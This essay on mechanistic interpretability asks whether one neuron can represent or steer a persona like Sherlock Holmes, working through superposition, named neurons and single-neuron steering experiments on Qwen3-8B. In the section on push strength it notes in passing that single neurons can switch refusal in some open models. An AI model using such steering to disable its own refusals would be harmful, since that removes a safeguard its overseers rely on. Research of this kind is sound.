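Sparse autoencoders give a very rough idea of how many features a model has. When Templeton and colleagues increased the size of their autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet from 1 million latents to 4 million and then 34 million, the number of live latents rose from about 1.0 million to 2.7 million and 11.7 million. The number showed no sign of levelling off, and rarer concepts needed larger autoencoders. Either a very large number of features or feature splitting would produce this pattern.

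A model also may not represent every feature that would be useful to it. Elhage and colleagues motivate premise 1 by pointing out that a model might benefit from an enormous number of features. That seems right, but a network with limited capacity can represent some things more coarsely instead. Cammarata saw this in a small image model that used one neuron for many kinds of car. A small language model might similarly have only a general feature for Victorian detectives. It would then play Holmes much as it played any other Victorian detective, and it would not need superposition to do so. Coarse features alone can't explain how a model plays Holmes and Poirot differently, but they make it harder to infer the number of features from the richness of the world.

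Even if a layer has more features than neurons, a character needs a neuron in only one layer. Suppose Qwen3-8B can imitate 50,000 people, real and fictional. Giving each a neuron would take about 11% of the 442,368 neurons in the *Neuron Persona Library*, or half that if a neuron's positive and negative activations could represent different people.

Premise 1 is plausible for features as a whole but gives only weak evidence about any famous character. A network has to represent cities, chemicals, idioms and programming functions as well as characters. If there are millions of features, most of them can't have a neuron each, however many layers there are. But Holmes is much more famous than most of these things, and in the toy networks the features with dedicated neurons tended to be the most important ones. A shortage of neurons would therefore probably affect an obscure character long before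 it affected Holmes.

### Traits that are nearly always on

Overlapping directions interfere mainly when their features occur together, and most features rarely do. Elhage and colleagues point out, for example, that most tokens in a text don't refer to Martin Luther King. Most don't refer to Holmes either, so the direction for Holmes could overlap with many others and cause little interference.

A chatbot is polite in almost every reply, so a politeness feature might interfere with overlapping features on almost every token. In the toy networks, features that were both frequent and important each got their own dimension. If real models behave the same way, the traits that users notice most could also have their own dimensions.

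A model could give some traits a whole dimension each and leave almost as much room for its other features. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Scherlis and colleagues (2022) that if you add up the fraction of a dimension each feature has to itself, the total is at most the number of dimensions. In a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates and a million features, giving a hundred traits a whole dimension each would leave 3,996 dimensions for the remaining features to share. That is about 0.0040 of a dimension per feature, compared with 0.0041 if all the features shared equally.

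It is less clear that a model would gain anything from doing so, because a feature that is almost always on is in one respect as easy to share with as a rare one. Scherlis and colleagues studied a toy model with independent features and a quadratic loss. They measured each feature $f$ from its average value, so that $f$ is zero when the feature is at its usual level. Sharing dimensions can be the best arrangement for features of middling importance if

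$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f^4]}{\mathbb{E}[f^2]^2} > 3$$

This ratio, called kurtosis, is large when a feature is usually near its average and occasionally far from it. For a feature that is on with probability $p$ and otherwise off, it works out as

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 3$$

which is greater than 3 when $p$ is below about 21% or above about 79%. A trait that is present 95% of the time has the same kurtosis as one that is present 5% of the time. This makes sense, because a constant feature causes constant interference, and a network can subtract a constant with a bias. Only the exceptions disturb other features. The hardest traits to share with, by this measure, are those that are on about half the time.

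Shi and colleagues warn against applying the threshold to other models without checking the assumptions. Real traits also vary in strength, so treating them as "on" or "off" is a simplification. Still, the calculation undermines the idea that a trait must have its own dimension because it appears in every reply.

Frequent features can also merge. Shi and colleagues cite Tom McGrath's calculation for a toy network with two features, one dimension and no bias. When both features were frequent and important, the best solution could give them nearly the same weight, about 0.71 each, even though they occurred independently. The network then represented roughly their sum, which did not show which feature was present. An assistant's politeness and helpfulness seem good candidates for merging because they nearly always occur together. One direction might then control a general assistant manner, while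 no direction controlled politeness alone.

Some overlap between traits is useful, although the discussion so far has treated overlap only as a drawback. Kozlowski and colleagues compared the positions of 301 words on their 28 scales with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people. In the models' word vectors, three dimensions captured 40% to 55% of the variation across all 28 scales. If the scales had been unrelated and equally variable, three dimensions would have captured about 11%, or slightly more by chance. The three dimensions resembled those that psychologists have found in human ratings since the 1950s: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive.

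When Kozlowski and colleagues applied a standard transformation that removes correlations between directions, the match with human ratings became about 20% worse. The overlap between "kind" and "beautiful" therefore contains information about how people use the words. This evidence comes from the model's input word vectors, and a speaker's traits may work differently in later layers. But it suggests that traits would overlap even in a model with enough dimensions to represent each one separately. Premise 2 gives the wrong reason for the overlap, but the overlap still supports the conclusion.

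### Missing the neuron axes

If a layer has many more features than neurons, most of those features can't line up with single neurons. A layer of Qwen3-8B has 12,288 neurons, so there are 24,576 directions that involve only one neuron, counting positive and negative activations separately. If the layer represented a million features, at most 2.5% of them could have one of these directions, and the rest would each have to involve at least two neurons.

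This argument is sound for most features, but someone looking for a Holmes neuron cares about only one feature, and the arithmetic allows that feature to be among the 2.5%.

A feature can line up with a single neuron even when several other features also use that neuron. Suppose five feature directions are spaced evenly around a plane, and one of them, which we'll call Holmes, lies exactly along the first neuron's axis. Switching off that neuron removes Holmes completely. But the other four features also have components on that axis, of 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. Increasing the neuron's activation would therefore turn Holmes on and also raise the readings of the two features with positive components.

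*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a layer representing more features than it has neurons must have some polysemantic neurons, but the others can still be dedicated to single features.

A trait could also involve more than one neuron but far fewer than thousands. Elhage and colleagues call a code partially aligned with the neurons if each feature involves only a few of them. A trait on five neurons would be distributed if each of those neurons also helped represent other traits, but an experimenter could still push all five at once fairly easily.

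#### Why alignment can pay

Elhage and colleagues describe two opposing pressures on a layer: crowding pushes features away from the neuron axes, while the nonlinear step pushes them towards the axes. They therefore think the architecture encourages features to align with the neuron axes but doesn't guarantee it. How far each pressure prevails in a real model is an empirical question. The 2026 audits by Cammarata and by Tigges and colleagues suggest that alignment is much more common in current language models than researchers had thought.

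The encouragement is strongest for features that a layer has to compute. Suppose that the stream contains one feature for "the speaker is a detective" and another for "the speaker is being sarcastic", each either 0 or 1. A neuron can detect the combination by computing

$$\text{ReLU}(f_1 + f_2 - 1)$$

which is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. No linear step can do this, so the new feature first appears in the activations of the neurons. A model can spread the work over several neurons, as some designed networks do, but one is enough. Features that a layer merely passes on have no such reason to line up with its neurons. A neuron for Holmes is therefore likelier in a layer that works out that the speaker is Holmes than in one that only uses the result. The small neuron sets that Arora and colleagues found for subject–verb agreement fit this account.

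#### A dimension is not a neuron

A trait can have a dimension of the residual stream to itself without having its own neuron. The stream's coordinates aren't special, so the trait's direction doesn't have to align with any of them, and neurons in every layer can add to it.

Suppose that politeness has its own direction and that a reading of 30 along it produces the model's usual politeness. One neuron might add all 30, or 300 neurons might add 0.1 each. The later layers would receive the same reading either way, so the model would be equally polite. But switching off the single neuron would remove the politeness, while switching off one of the 300 would reduce the reading by only a third of one percent. So even if important features get their own dimensions, as they do in the toy networks, we can't infer from this how many neurons control politeness.

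### A character as a bundle of attributes

In the toy networks, a feature is a single number. Sycophancy can naturally be treated as a feature, but Holmes has a name, an address, a way of talking, a best friend, beliefs and some fairly consistent aims. Shi and colleagues note that even some ordinary concepts in language models span several dimensions, and that some quantities follow curves rather than straight lines. A whole character seems unlikely to be simpler.

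A model could instead represent a character as a combination of attributes that it also uses for other characters. Suppose that it has 200 attributes, such as "detective", "Victorian", "vain" and "speaks in long sentences", and that each character has ten of them. The number of possible characters is

$$\binom{200}{10} = 22{,}451{,}004{,}309{,}013{,}280$$

or about $2.2 \times 10^{16}$. Now give each attribute its own neuron. This takes 1.6% of the neurons in one layer of Qwen3-8B. Every neuron is monosemantic, the 200 directions are all perpendicular, and no attribute interferes with another, so there is no superposition at all. Yet Holmes is a pattern over ten neurons, and each of those neurons takes part in about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ possible characters. This is a distributed code for characters by the standard definition.

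The conclusion that a character involves many neurons can therefore be true even if premises 1 to 3 are all false. Evidence that neurons are clean, however strong, doesn't imply that there is a Holmes neuron, because every neuron could be perfectly clean and stand for something smaller than Holmes.

A bundle also lets the model apply what it learns about one character to others, just as the network that learned about chimpanzees generalized to gorillas. Suppose Holmes and Poirot share four of their ten attributes, and the model learns that Holmes notices the mud on a visitor's boots by adding 0.1 to the weight from each of Holmes's ten attributes. Holmes then scores 1 and Poirot scores 0.4. A random character shares half an attribute with Holmes on average, so its average score is 0.05.

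Switching off the "detective" neuron in an ablation test would remove one of Holmes's ten attributes and leave him recognisable, but about one in twenty of all possible characters would also lose an attribute.

### Composition and superposition

In *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* (2023), Chris Olah argues that people use "distributed" for two different strategies, composition and superposition. In composition, a network represents a thing by combining features that have their own meanings, as in the bundle. Olah illustrates the difference between the strategies with codes for coloured shapes that the neuroscientist Thorpe devised in 1989. The table shows these codes for four colours and four shapes, which give 16 combinations.

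| Code | What one neuron stands for | Neurons needed | Distributed | Superposition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local | One coloured shape, such as a green square | 16 | No | No |
| Composed | One colour or one shape | 8 | Yes | No |
| Mixed | Part of several colours or of several shapes | Fewer than 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Dense | Part of the patterns for half the coloured shapes | 4 | Yes | Yes |

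The composed and dense codes save neurons in different ways, so Olah thinks it is a mistake to read the table as a scale from less distributed to more distributed. The composed code works because green squares and green circles have something in common. The dense code assigns an arbitrary pattern to each coloured shape, so there would be no particular reason for a network that learned something about green squares to apply it to green circles.

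The two strategies also compete for a limited number of activation patterns. A layer of $m$ on/off neurons has $2^m$ possible patterns. If $n$ features can occur in any combination, they need $2^n$ patterns, so the layer can represent at most $m$ features. If only one feature occurs at a time, it can represent up to $2^m$. Most real features fall between these extremes because only a few occur together. For example, each character has exactly ten of the 200 attributes, which gives about $2^{54.3}$ combinations, so in principle 55 neurons could represent them all. A network could use the other 145 neurons for something else, but it could then no longer determine from a single neuron whether a character is a detective.

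Such a compressed code would also handle new mixtures badly. A language model can probably play a Sherlock Holmes who became a pirate if asked. In a composed code, this means switching on "pirate" and perhaps switching off "Victorian". In a code with one arbitrary pattern for each familiar character, there may be no pattern for a pirate Holmes, and changing a few neurons could produce a different character. Language models mix characters easily, which is a reason to expect a lot of composition, but this behaviour doesn't show how the neurons are arranged.

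Probes make it easy to mistake a local code for a composed one. Olah points out that a linear probe could detect "red" in the local code for coloured shapes by adding up the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on, even though the code has no feature for red. In the same way, a probe could identify detectives in a layer with one neuron per character. Pushing along the probe's direction would be more informative, because it would make the current character more like a detective in a composed code but turn on the neurons for Holmes, Poirot and Miss Marple together in a local one.

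Unlike a composed code, a local code lets the next layer pick out any set of things in a single linear step. For example, a linear step can pick out black circles and white triangles, without black triangles or white circles, if each combination has its own neuron, but not if colour and shape have separate neurons. A neuron for each character would make it easier for a model to store something true only of Holmes and Dracula.

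Like other distributed codes, a composed code can become ambiguous when two characters are present at once. A transformer can partly avoid this problem because each token has its own stream, so Holmes's attributes can be stored at Holmes's name and Watson's at Watson's name. The problem may not arise for a persona, since the model usually has to represent only one speaker at a time.

### What a bundle leaves out

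A model's representation of Holmes can't consist only of attributes he shares with other characters. If it did, two characters with the same ten attributes would have the same representation, and a parody that made Holmes stupid would turn him into a different character. Readers still recognise a stupid Holmes, and a model that can do the same needs something that stays constant while the attributes change, such as a feature for his name or identity.

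Holmes's identity is the best candidate for a single neuron. Being a detective doesn't imply the name "Sherlock" or the address in Baker Street, so the model gains little by representing those facts with neurons it also uses for Poirot. It would do better to attach them to Holmes's identity and attach the habit of inspecting boots to detectives in general. Holmes could then have his own neuron for his identity and share the neurons for nearly everything else about him with other characters.

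A later layer could also build a Holmes neuron from the bundle. Suppose a neuron gives each of Holmes's ten attributes a weight of 1 and has a bias of −5. Its activation is 5 for Holmes, 3 for a version of Holmes that lacks two of the attributes, and 1 for any other character who shares six of them. Only about one in two million random combinations of ten attributes would activate it. But real characters aren't random combinations, and other Victorian detectives might well activate it weakly, as people around Trump activate Cammarata's Trump neuron. The same model can therefore have both a distributed representation of Holmes and a neuron that responds almost only to him.

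### Representation and control

If all we know about a trait is that a language model has it, the argument gives us reason to expect that the trait involves more than one neuron, and we can be more confident of this for a whole character. The strongest reason is that characters have so much in common that sharing neurons between them would be worthwhile even if neurons were plentiful. The argument from crowding is weaker because it depends on an unknown number of features and allows exceptions for important ones. Neither reason rules out a neuron dedicated to Holmes.

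One neuron could switch on Holmes even if the model represents him with ten distributed features and uses each of them for other characters too. A neuron's output vector can point in any direction, including along the sum of the ten feature directions. If those directions are perpendicular and have length 1, a vector of length 1 along their sum overlaps with each of them by $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32. Multiplying that vector by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16, raises all ten features by 1.

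A neuron might not need to add all ten attributes. If it added only "Victorian" and "detective", later layers that had learned how often those attributes appear with Holmes might supply the rest. That one neuron would then be enough to produce Holmes while storing very little about him.

Some evidence suggests that single output vectors can control behaviour effectively. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons in open models by what activated them and what they contributed, and found that the neurons' output vectors steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Testing whether one neuron can make Qwen3-8B adopt the Holmes persona requires intervening on the neurons and examining the model's output, because knowing how the model represents Holmes doesn't settle the question.

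## Neurons that respond to one person, character or mood

Some neurons respond so selectively that researchers have named them after a person, a character or a mood. If one neuron can control a persona, it may well be one of these. But researchers based these names on very different kinds of evidence, and most of a neuron's activations can be unrelated to its name.

### The sentiment neuron

The best-known early case is a unit that tracks whether a review is favourable. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews, without labels showing which were positive. The network processed the text one byte at a time, predicting the next byte and storing a running summary in 4,096 units (memory cells, not MLP neurons).

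To find out what the summary contained, they trained a simple classifier to predict a review's sentiment from the units' values at the end of the text. With few labelled examples, it worked best with an L1 penalty, which pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero. This suggested that only a few units mattered, and when the team looked at the weights, one unit stood out. A single threshold on that unit classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. They took this to suggest that the unit held almost all of the model's information about sentiment. When they fixed the unit's value while the model was writing, the reviews were usually favourable or unfavourable depending on the value they chose.

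The other 4,095 units might do just as well without that unit, so the two accuracies don't show that it alone holds the information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* by training new classifiers on four sets of reviews, with and without the unit.

| Reviews | All units | Sentiment unit alone | All except the sentiment unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
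| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76% | 88.52% | 91.87% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52% | 84.52% | 86.96% |
| Customer reviews | 91.38% | 88.33% | 90.72% |
| IMDB | 92.28% | 91.46% | 91.77% |

Removing the sentiment unit never lowered performance by more than 0.7 percentage points, and the remaining units always did better than the sentiment unit alone. On the Treebank, Donnelly and Roegiest also trained classifiers on 1,000 random groups of 100 units, and most of these did better than the sentiment unit too.

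This shows that sentiment is not confined to one unit, but not how much the network depends on that unit. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment unit from the classifier's input but left it in the network, where it could still influence the other units as the network processed the text. Some of the sentiment those units carried may therefore have come from it.

The unit also doesn't quite represent a trait. Radford and colleagues describe its value as a running estimate of local sentiment, and the network's full summary of a text depends heavily on how the text ends. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Treebank sentence, the accuracy of the classifier that uses all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. Sentiment also helps predict much of what a reviewer will write, so tracking it is more useful in a network trained only on reviews than in a general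 language model, which has many other things to track.

### Spider-Man and Donald Trump in an image model

The most striking neurons for individuals come from CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues examined the last convolutional layer in the part of CLIP that processes images. One neuron there responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, and pictures of the word "spider". The researchers compared this neuron with a human brain cell that responded to Halle Berry. The CLIP neuron is less specific than that comparison suggests, because it also responds to real spiders and to other heroes and villains from the Spider-Man films and comics.

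Another neuron responds to Donald Trump in photographs, caricatures and effigies. It also responds to "Make America Great Again" hats and, more weakly, to associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Its activation is most negative for images of subjects such as rappers, the video game *Fortnite*, civil rights activists and rainbow flags. Goh and colleagues collected about 650 images that activated the neuron to different degrees, and sorted them by content without seeing the activations. Over 90% of the images with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. The median activation for photographs of other public figures roughly followed how closely people associate them with him, so the neuron's response is more graded than all-or-nothing.

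Trump was the only person for whom the researchers found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. Whether another person had one seemed to depend partly on chance, and partly on how often they appeared in the training data and how strongly people reacted to them. This fits the toy networks, where important features were the most likely to get their own neurons. But CLIP represents the vast majority of the people it recognises with combinations of neurons. For example, the Trump neuron's weak response to Pence is part of how CLIP represents Pence.

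Even a combination of neurons isn't always easy to find. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a post that accompanied the paper, mentions that CLIP can often identify San Francisco in a photograph, and sometimes the neighbourhood. The researchers found no San Francisco neuron, and CLIP's representation of the city didn't seem to break down neatly into concepts such as "California" and "city".

Moods seem to depend much more on combinations of neurons. CLIP has dozens of neurons for emotions, including one that responds both to smiles and to words like "joy", but English has far more words for emotions than CLIP has neurons for them. Goh and colleagues calculated which image neurons contribute most to a match with sentences such as "I feel bored". Boredom combined a "relaxed" neuron with a "grumpy" one, and jealousy combined "success" with "grumpy". A neuron that mainly responds to prisons helps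 to represent feeling persecuted. The grumpy neuron responds consistently enough to be named, but increasing its activation could shift CLIP's representation towards boredom, jealousy or something else, depending on which other neurons are active.

### Selectivity and the base rate

A neuron's selectivity is how closely its activations match the presence of one thing. Two numbers describe it. Recall is the share of passages about Spider-Man that activate the neuron. Precision is the share of the neuron's activations that occur on passages about Spider-Man. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, combine the two into a score called F1, which is high only if both are:

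$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is easy to misjudge because it depends on how common the subject is. Suppose a neuron activates on 95% of passages about Spider-Man and 0.1% of all other passages, and one passage in 100,000 is about Spider-Man. Among ten million passages, 100 are about Spider-Man, and the neuron activates on 95 of them. It also activates on about 10,000 of the other 9,999,900. So only 95 of its 10,095 activations are on passages about Spider-Man, a precision of 0.9%.

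In general, if the neuron activates on a share $r$ of the relevant passages and a share $q$ of the others, and a share $b$ of all passages are relevant, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + q(1-b)}$$

For half of this neuron's activations to be about Spider-Man, $q$ would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 105,000.

An experimenter could easily miss this. On a test set of 1,000 passages about Spider-Man and 1,000 others, the neuron would activate on about 950 of the first group and one of the second, giving a precision of 99.9% and an F1 score of 0.97. Those figures would apply to text in general only if half of it were about Spider-Man.

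Gurnee and colleagues ran into this problem with a neuron for the titles of scientific papers. It had an F1 score above 0.95 on their test data, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations in ordinary text. Most of the rest were on section titles, so the neuron was still easy to interpret but represented something broader than its label.

Other measures of selectivity have the same weakness. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses average precision, which ranks sentences by how strongly they activate a neuron. At each relevant sentence, it computes the precision, which is the fraction of sentences up to that rank that are relevant, and then it averages these values. If three relevant sentences are in first, second and fifth place, the score is $(1 + 1 + \tfrac35)/3$, or 0.87. For the same neuron, having ten times as many irrelevant sentences of the same kind would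 push the third relevant sentence down to about 23rd place and lower the score to 0.71.

### How strength changes the figure

The 0.9% precision includes every activation, however weak. If passages about Spider-Man tend to activate the neuron more strongly than other passages, ignoring weak activations raises the precision. The top row of this table repeats the example above, and the other rows use made-up but plausible numbers for the same ten million passages.

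| Activations counted | Spider-Man passages | Other passages | Share about Spider-Man |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Above 5 | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| Above 10 | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| Above 20 | 20 | 1 | 95% |

Raising the threshold lowers recall from 95% to 20%. It increases the share of Spider-Man passages only because the other passages drop out faster. If both kinds had the same distribution of activation strengths, the share would stay at 0.9% at every threshold.

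The figure of over 90% for CLIP's Trump neuron describes activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero. Goh and colleagues report that strong activations are far rarer than weak ones, and they had to check millions of images to find enough examples at the extremes. They also note that their plots show precision but not recall, because any images of Trump that the neuron didn't respond strongly to would be lost among the huge number of images with activations near zero.

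Which threshold to use depends on the purpose. If the Spider-Man neuron were used to flag every time a model mentioned him, a low threshold would give about a hundred false alarms for every real one. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons as detectors, choosing them to detect harmful text, and found that they generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A researcher explaining what a model does can reasonably give strong activations more weight, since Tigges and colleagues found that the model depends on them more.

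### Why the strongest examples mislead

A list of a neuron's strongest activations does not show how often the neuron activates on other topics. In the table above, 20 of the 21 strongest activations are about Spider-Man, but 99% of all the neuron's activations are about other things.

A neuron can also respond to a different subject when it activates more weakly. One CLIP neuron activates most strongly for flags, country names and other national symbols of East Africa. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images across its range of activation strengths and found that at medium strength, which is much more common, it seemed to respond mostly to people's ethnicity. They suggest that this is because almost any picture of a person gives weak evidence about a region, whereas a flag is rare and gives strong evidence. If a Holmes neuron worked the same way, its strongest activations might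 all be for his name, while most of its activations related to Victorian England.

A list of a neuron's top examples can suggest the wrong subject. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to the phrase "prime factors" and to many unrelated phrases. In a search through ten billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest examples were German words that begin with "Schönhe", such as the word for beauty. In a larger test, they found neurons that seemed to respond to the names of athletes in particular sports. When they averaged each neuron's activation over every token in the vocabulary, they found that most of these neurons responded to the sport in general, and the supposed hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

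A neuron's rare second role is the hardest thing to rule out. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron in a current language model that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. The two may well be related, since tornadoes are common on Colorado's eastern plains, but a short list of examples could miss the tornado role entirely. Sampling activations at every strength helps, but it would probably still miss a role that appears once in a billion tokens.

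### A neuron for French text

French is in one way the closest of these cases to a persona, because both are properties of a whole text and affect nearly every word. Gurnee and colleagues expected such properties to have their own neurons, because a document can have several of them at once, and interference with a feature that is active throughout would hurt the model's performance.

The researchers looked for neurons that identify a passage's language in seven models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They averaged each neuron's activation over a passage and tested how well that average identified the language. They then recorded the best neuron's activation on every token, in case it responded only to, say, French nouns. It was active on French text and almost nowhere else. The exceptions included French names in text in other languages.

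In the ablation test, setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest. If the average loss had been 2 in both, the typical probability of the correct token would have fallen by about 15% in the small model and 0.4% in the large one. The large model has about 43 times as many neurons, and the effect was one-fortieth as large. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but it would not be surprising if a single neuron mattered less when many more contributed to the prediction.

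The large model could have either a distributed code for French or many neurons dedicated to it. The ablations hardly affected other languages and contexts, which favours dedicated neurons.

Chinese does not follow this pattern. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) looked for language neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and classified 93.3% of those associated with Chinese as shared with other languages. The group shared by Chinese and Japanese alone made up 57.6%. Methods that look for neurons dedicated to a single language largely missed the neurons that help with Chinese. A search for a Holmes neuron could fail in the same way if Holmes and Poirot share neurons.

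### People in large language models

Cammarata's Trump neuron, which is in a language model, has much the same associations as the one in CLIP. Cammarata also labelled the images for the CLIP study, so the two findings are not fully independent. But the two models learned from different kinds of data, which suggests that the associations come from how people write about and depict Trump rather than from a quirk of one network.

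Far more text is about voyages and steam engines than about the Titanic, so the Titanic neuron's weak activations on those topics could easily outnumber its strong ones, as in the Spider-Man example. "Titanic" would still be a fair name for what activates the neuron most strongly, but a less specific guess would better predict what causes a typical activation.

The strongest evidence for neurons that matter to one person or place comes from *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), which looks for "entity cells" in Qwen2.5-7B. The method runs the model on many templated prompts about the same person or place, records every MLP neuron's activation on the last token of the name, and looks for a neuron that responds consistently across the prompts. Suppressing such a neuron made the model fail to recall facts specifically about that person or place, and activating one neuron was often enough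 to make the model recall them.

Shone and Dunlap, however, found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Both results can hold if the facts themselves are spread over many neurons and the model reaches them through the entity cell. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* calls the cells "access points", which fits this explanation. Templated prompts also provide little evidence about precision, because they leave out nearly everything else that might activate the neuron.

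An entity cell for Holmes would match the identity feature well, since that feature keeps his name and address together while the rest of his character varies. The model would need this cell to recall that he lives in Baker Street. But a model can recall this while speaking as itself, so the cell's role in recall wouldn't show whether it could make the model speak as Holmes.

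## Whether pushing one neuron can produce a persona

In the autumn of 2026, several people pushed single neurons in language models and read their output. With one neuron pushed up, Qwen3-8B answered "Who are you?" with "I am a smallpox virus". Whether that neuron controls a persona depends on what "control" means.

### Five tests of control

Control can mean at least five things, and each needs its own experiment.

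| Test | What must be true of a Holmes neuron | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficiency | Activating it makes the model speak as Holmes unprompted | Push the neuron and read the reply |
| Necessity | Without it, the model can't play Holmes | Switch it off and ask for Holmes |
| Specificity | It changes the persona and little else, and equally strong pushes elsewhere don't have the same effect | Test unrelated tasks, other neurons and random directions |
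| Natural range | It works at activations that ordinary text produces | Limit the push to the neuron's highest natural activation |
| Persistence | Holmes stays when the questions change | Use many prompts and longer conversations |

A neuron can pass some of these tests and fail others. If each of fifty neurons can produce the Holmes persona on its own, every one is sufficient but none is necessary. A neuron can also be necessary without being sufficient, as when Holmes appears only if two neurons are active together.

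Someone who only wants an easy way to make a chatbot talk like Holmes needs sufficiency, specificity and persistence. For that purpose, the push can take the neuron far beyond the activations that ordinary text produces. Necessity and natural range matter more to someone who wants to know how the model plays Holmes when a user asks it to.

### Pushing every neuron in Qwen3-8B

Joshua Fonseca Rivera built the *Neuron Persona Library* in October 2026, inspired by Sauers's experiments in steering with single neurons. For neuron $n$ in layer $L$, Rivera added a multiple of the neuron's output vector $w_n$ to the residual stream after that layer:

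$$h_L \leftarrow h_L + c\,w_n, \qquad c = \pm\,\alpha\,\frac{r_L}{\lVert w_n\rVert}$$

Here $r_L$ is the stream's median length after layer $L$, computed over all the prompt's tokens except the first. Dividing by $\lVert w_n\rVert$ cancels the length of the output vector, so for a given $\alpha$ the push is the same size for every neuron in a layer. For example, if $r_L$ is 100 and $\alpha$ is 1.25, the push has length 125.

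Rivera pushed each of the 442,368 neurons up and then down, for a total of 884,736 combinations, and asked "Who are you?" each time. The model always chose the highest-scoring next token and wrote at most 160 tokens. Rivera started with a push of $\alpha = 1.25$. If the reply was incoherent, Rivera tried again at 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5, and kept the strongest push that gave a coherent reply. Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from Anthropic, compared each reply with Qwen's normal answer, assigned it a category and a persona name, and scored its weirdness and coherence out of 10.

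In 34,220 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074 replies went off topic. Each neuron accounted for two of the replies, so between 17,110 and 34,220 neurons produced a persona, or 3.9% to 7.7% of the neurons in the model. Because so many neurons can displace the assistant persona, it is very unlikely that any one of them is specialized for doing so.

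Rivera generated 1,891,603 replies in total, about a million of which were retries. No combination was retried more than three times, so at least 38% of the pushes at full strength failed to give a coherent reply.

Under strong pushes, about a third of the coherent replies also changed when Rivera altered only which prompts the computer processed together. Regrouping the prompts slightly changes the rounding in the calculations. If two possible next tokens have almost equal scores, this can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply then differs. Rivera reran 580 clear personas in three such groupings, and 536 (92%) reproduced. That is good evidence for the clear cases, but less clear personas would probably reproduce less often.

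No human has checked Haiku's labels, and personas are rare enough for a small error rate to matter. If Haiku wrongly labelled 1% of the roughly 850,000 other replies as personas, those mistakes would make up about a quarter of the 34,220 it counted. Such errors would cast much more doubt on the total than on the individual examples, since anyone can read the smallpox reply and agree that it doesn't come from the usual assistant.

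The library therefore shows that pushing one neuron can be enough to change how a model describes itself. It is much weaker evidence that this can produce a persona, which also needs a voice and lasting traits. One short reply can show some of the voice but hardly any of the traits.

### How hard the pushes are

These pushes are "single-neuron" only in the sense that the added vector comes from one neuron. Like other steering vectors, it changes nearly every coordinate of the residual stream, and at $\alpha = 1.25$ it is longer than the vector it is added to.

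Before each layer reads the stream, the model rescales it to a standard length. What matters is therefore mostly how far the push turns the stream. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, found that a neuron's output vector usually starts out almost perpendicular to the stream. If the push is $g$ times as long as the stream, the two form the short sides of a right triangle, and the angle $\theta$ between the new stream and the output vector satisfies

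$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}$$

For the four strengths in the library, this gives:

| Push, in stream lengths | How far the stream turns | Cosine with the output vector | Original stream left after rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 27° | 0.45 | 89% |
| 0.75 | 37° | 0.60 | 80% |
| 1.0 | 45° | 0.71 | 71% |
| 1.25 | 51° | 0.78 | 62% |

Liu also measured how hard one can push a neuron before the text becomes repetitive or scrambled. Random neurons in Qwen3-4B reached that point at 1.37 stream lengths on average, and the averages for the other Qwen and Llama models were between 1.43 and 1.65. Google's Gemma-3-4B reached it at only 0.31. Liu didn't test Qwen3-8B, but if it resembles Qwen3-4B, the library's strongest pushes were just below the average neuron's breaking point and above that of some neurons, which would explain the million retries.

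Some behaviours change at much lower strengths. Liu describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that makes the model multiply two numbers instead of adding them at a cosine of about 0.3, which takes a push of roughly 0.31 stream lengths. A neuron in Qwen3-4B made the model reply in Chinese to all 12 English prompts that Liu tried. A third neuron, in Qwen3.5-2B, needs a cosine of about 0.6 and makes the model answer every simple sum with "mathematically impossible". Researchers have also found single neurons that switch refusal in some open models.

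Predicting which neurons will do something like this is hard. For 15 neurons not used to develop the theory, Liu predicted in advance whether each would change a behaviour before the text broke down. Eleven predictions were right, but Liu would have got ten right by predicting that all 15 would succeed. The strength of the push at which the text breaks down was easier to predict, with an average error of 0.14 in the cosine.

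#### Comparison with natural activations

Liu's measurements also suggest that the library's pushes are unnatural. Before any intervention, the cosine between the stream and a neuron's output vector was close to zero for nearly all the neurons, including most of those that could change a behaviour. Two exceptions had cosines of 0.24 and 0.36, both below the 0.45 that the library's weakest push produces. A neuron's rare strongest activations could raise the cosine further, so this comparison doesn't establish that the pushes are unnatural for any particular neuron.

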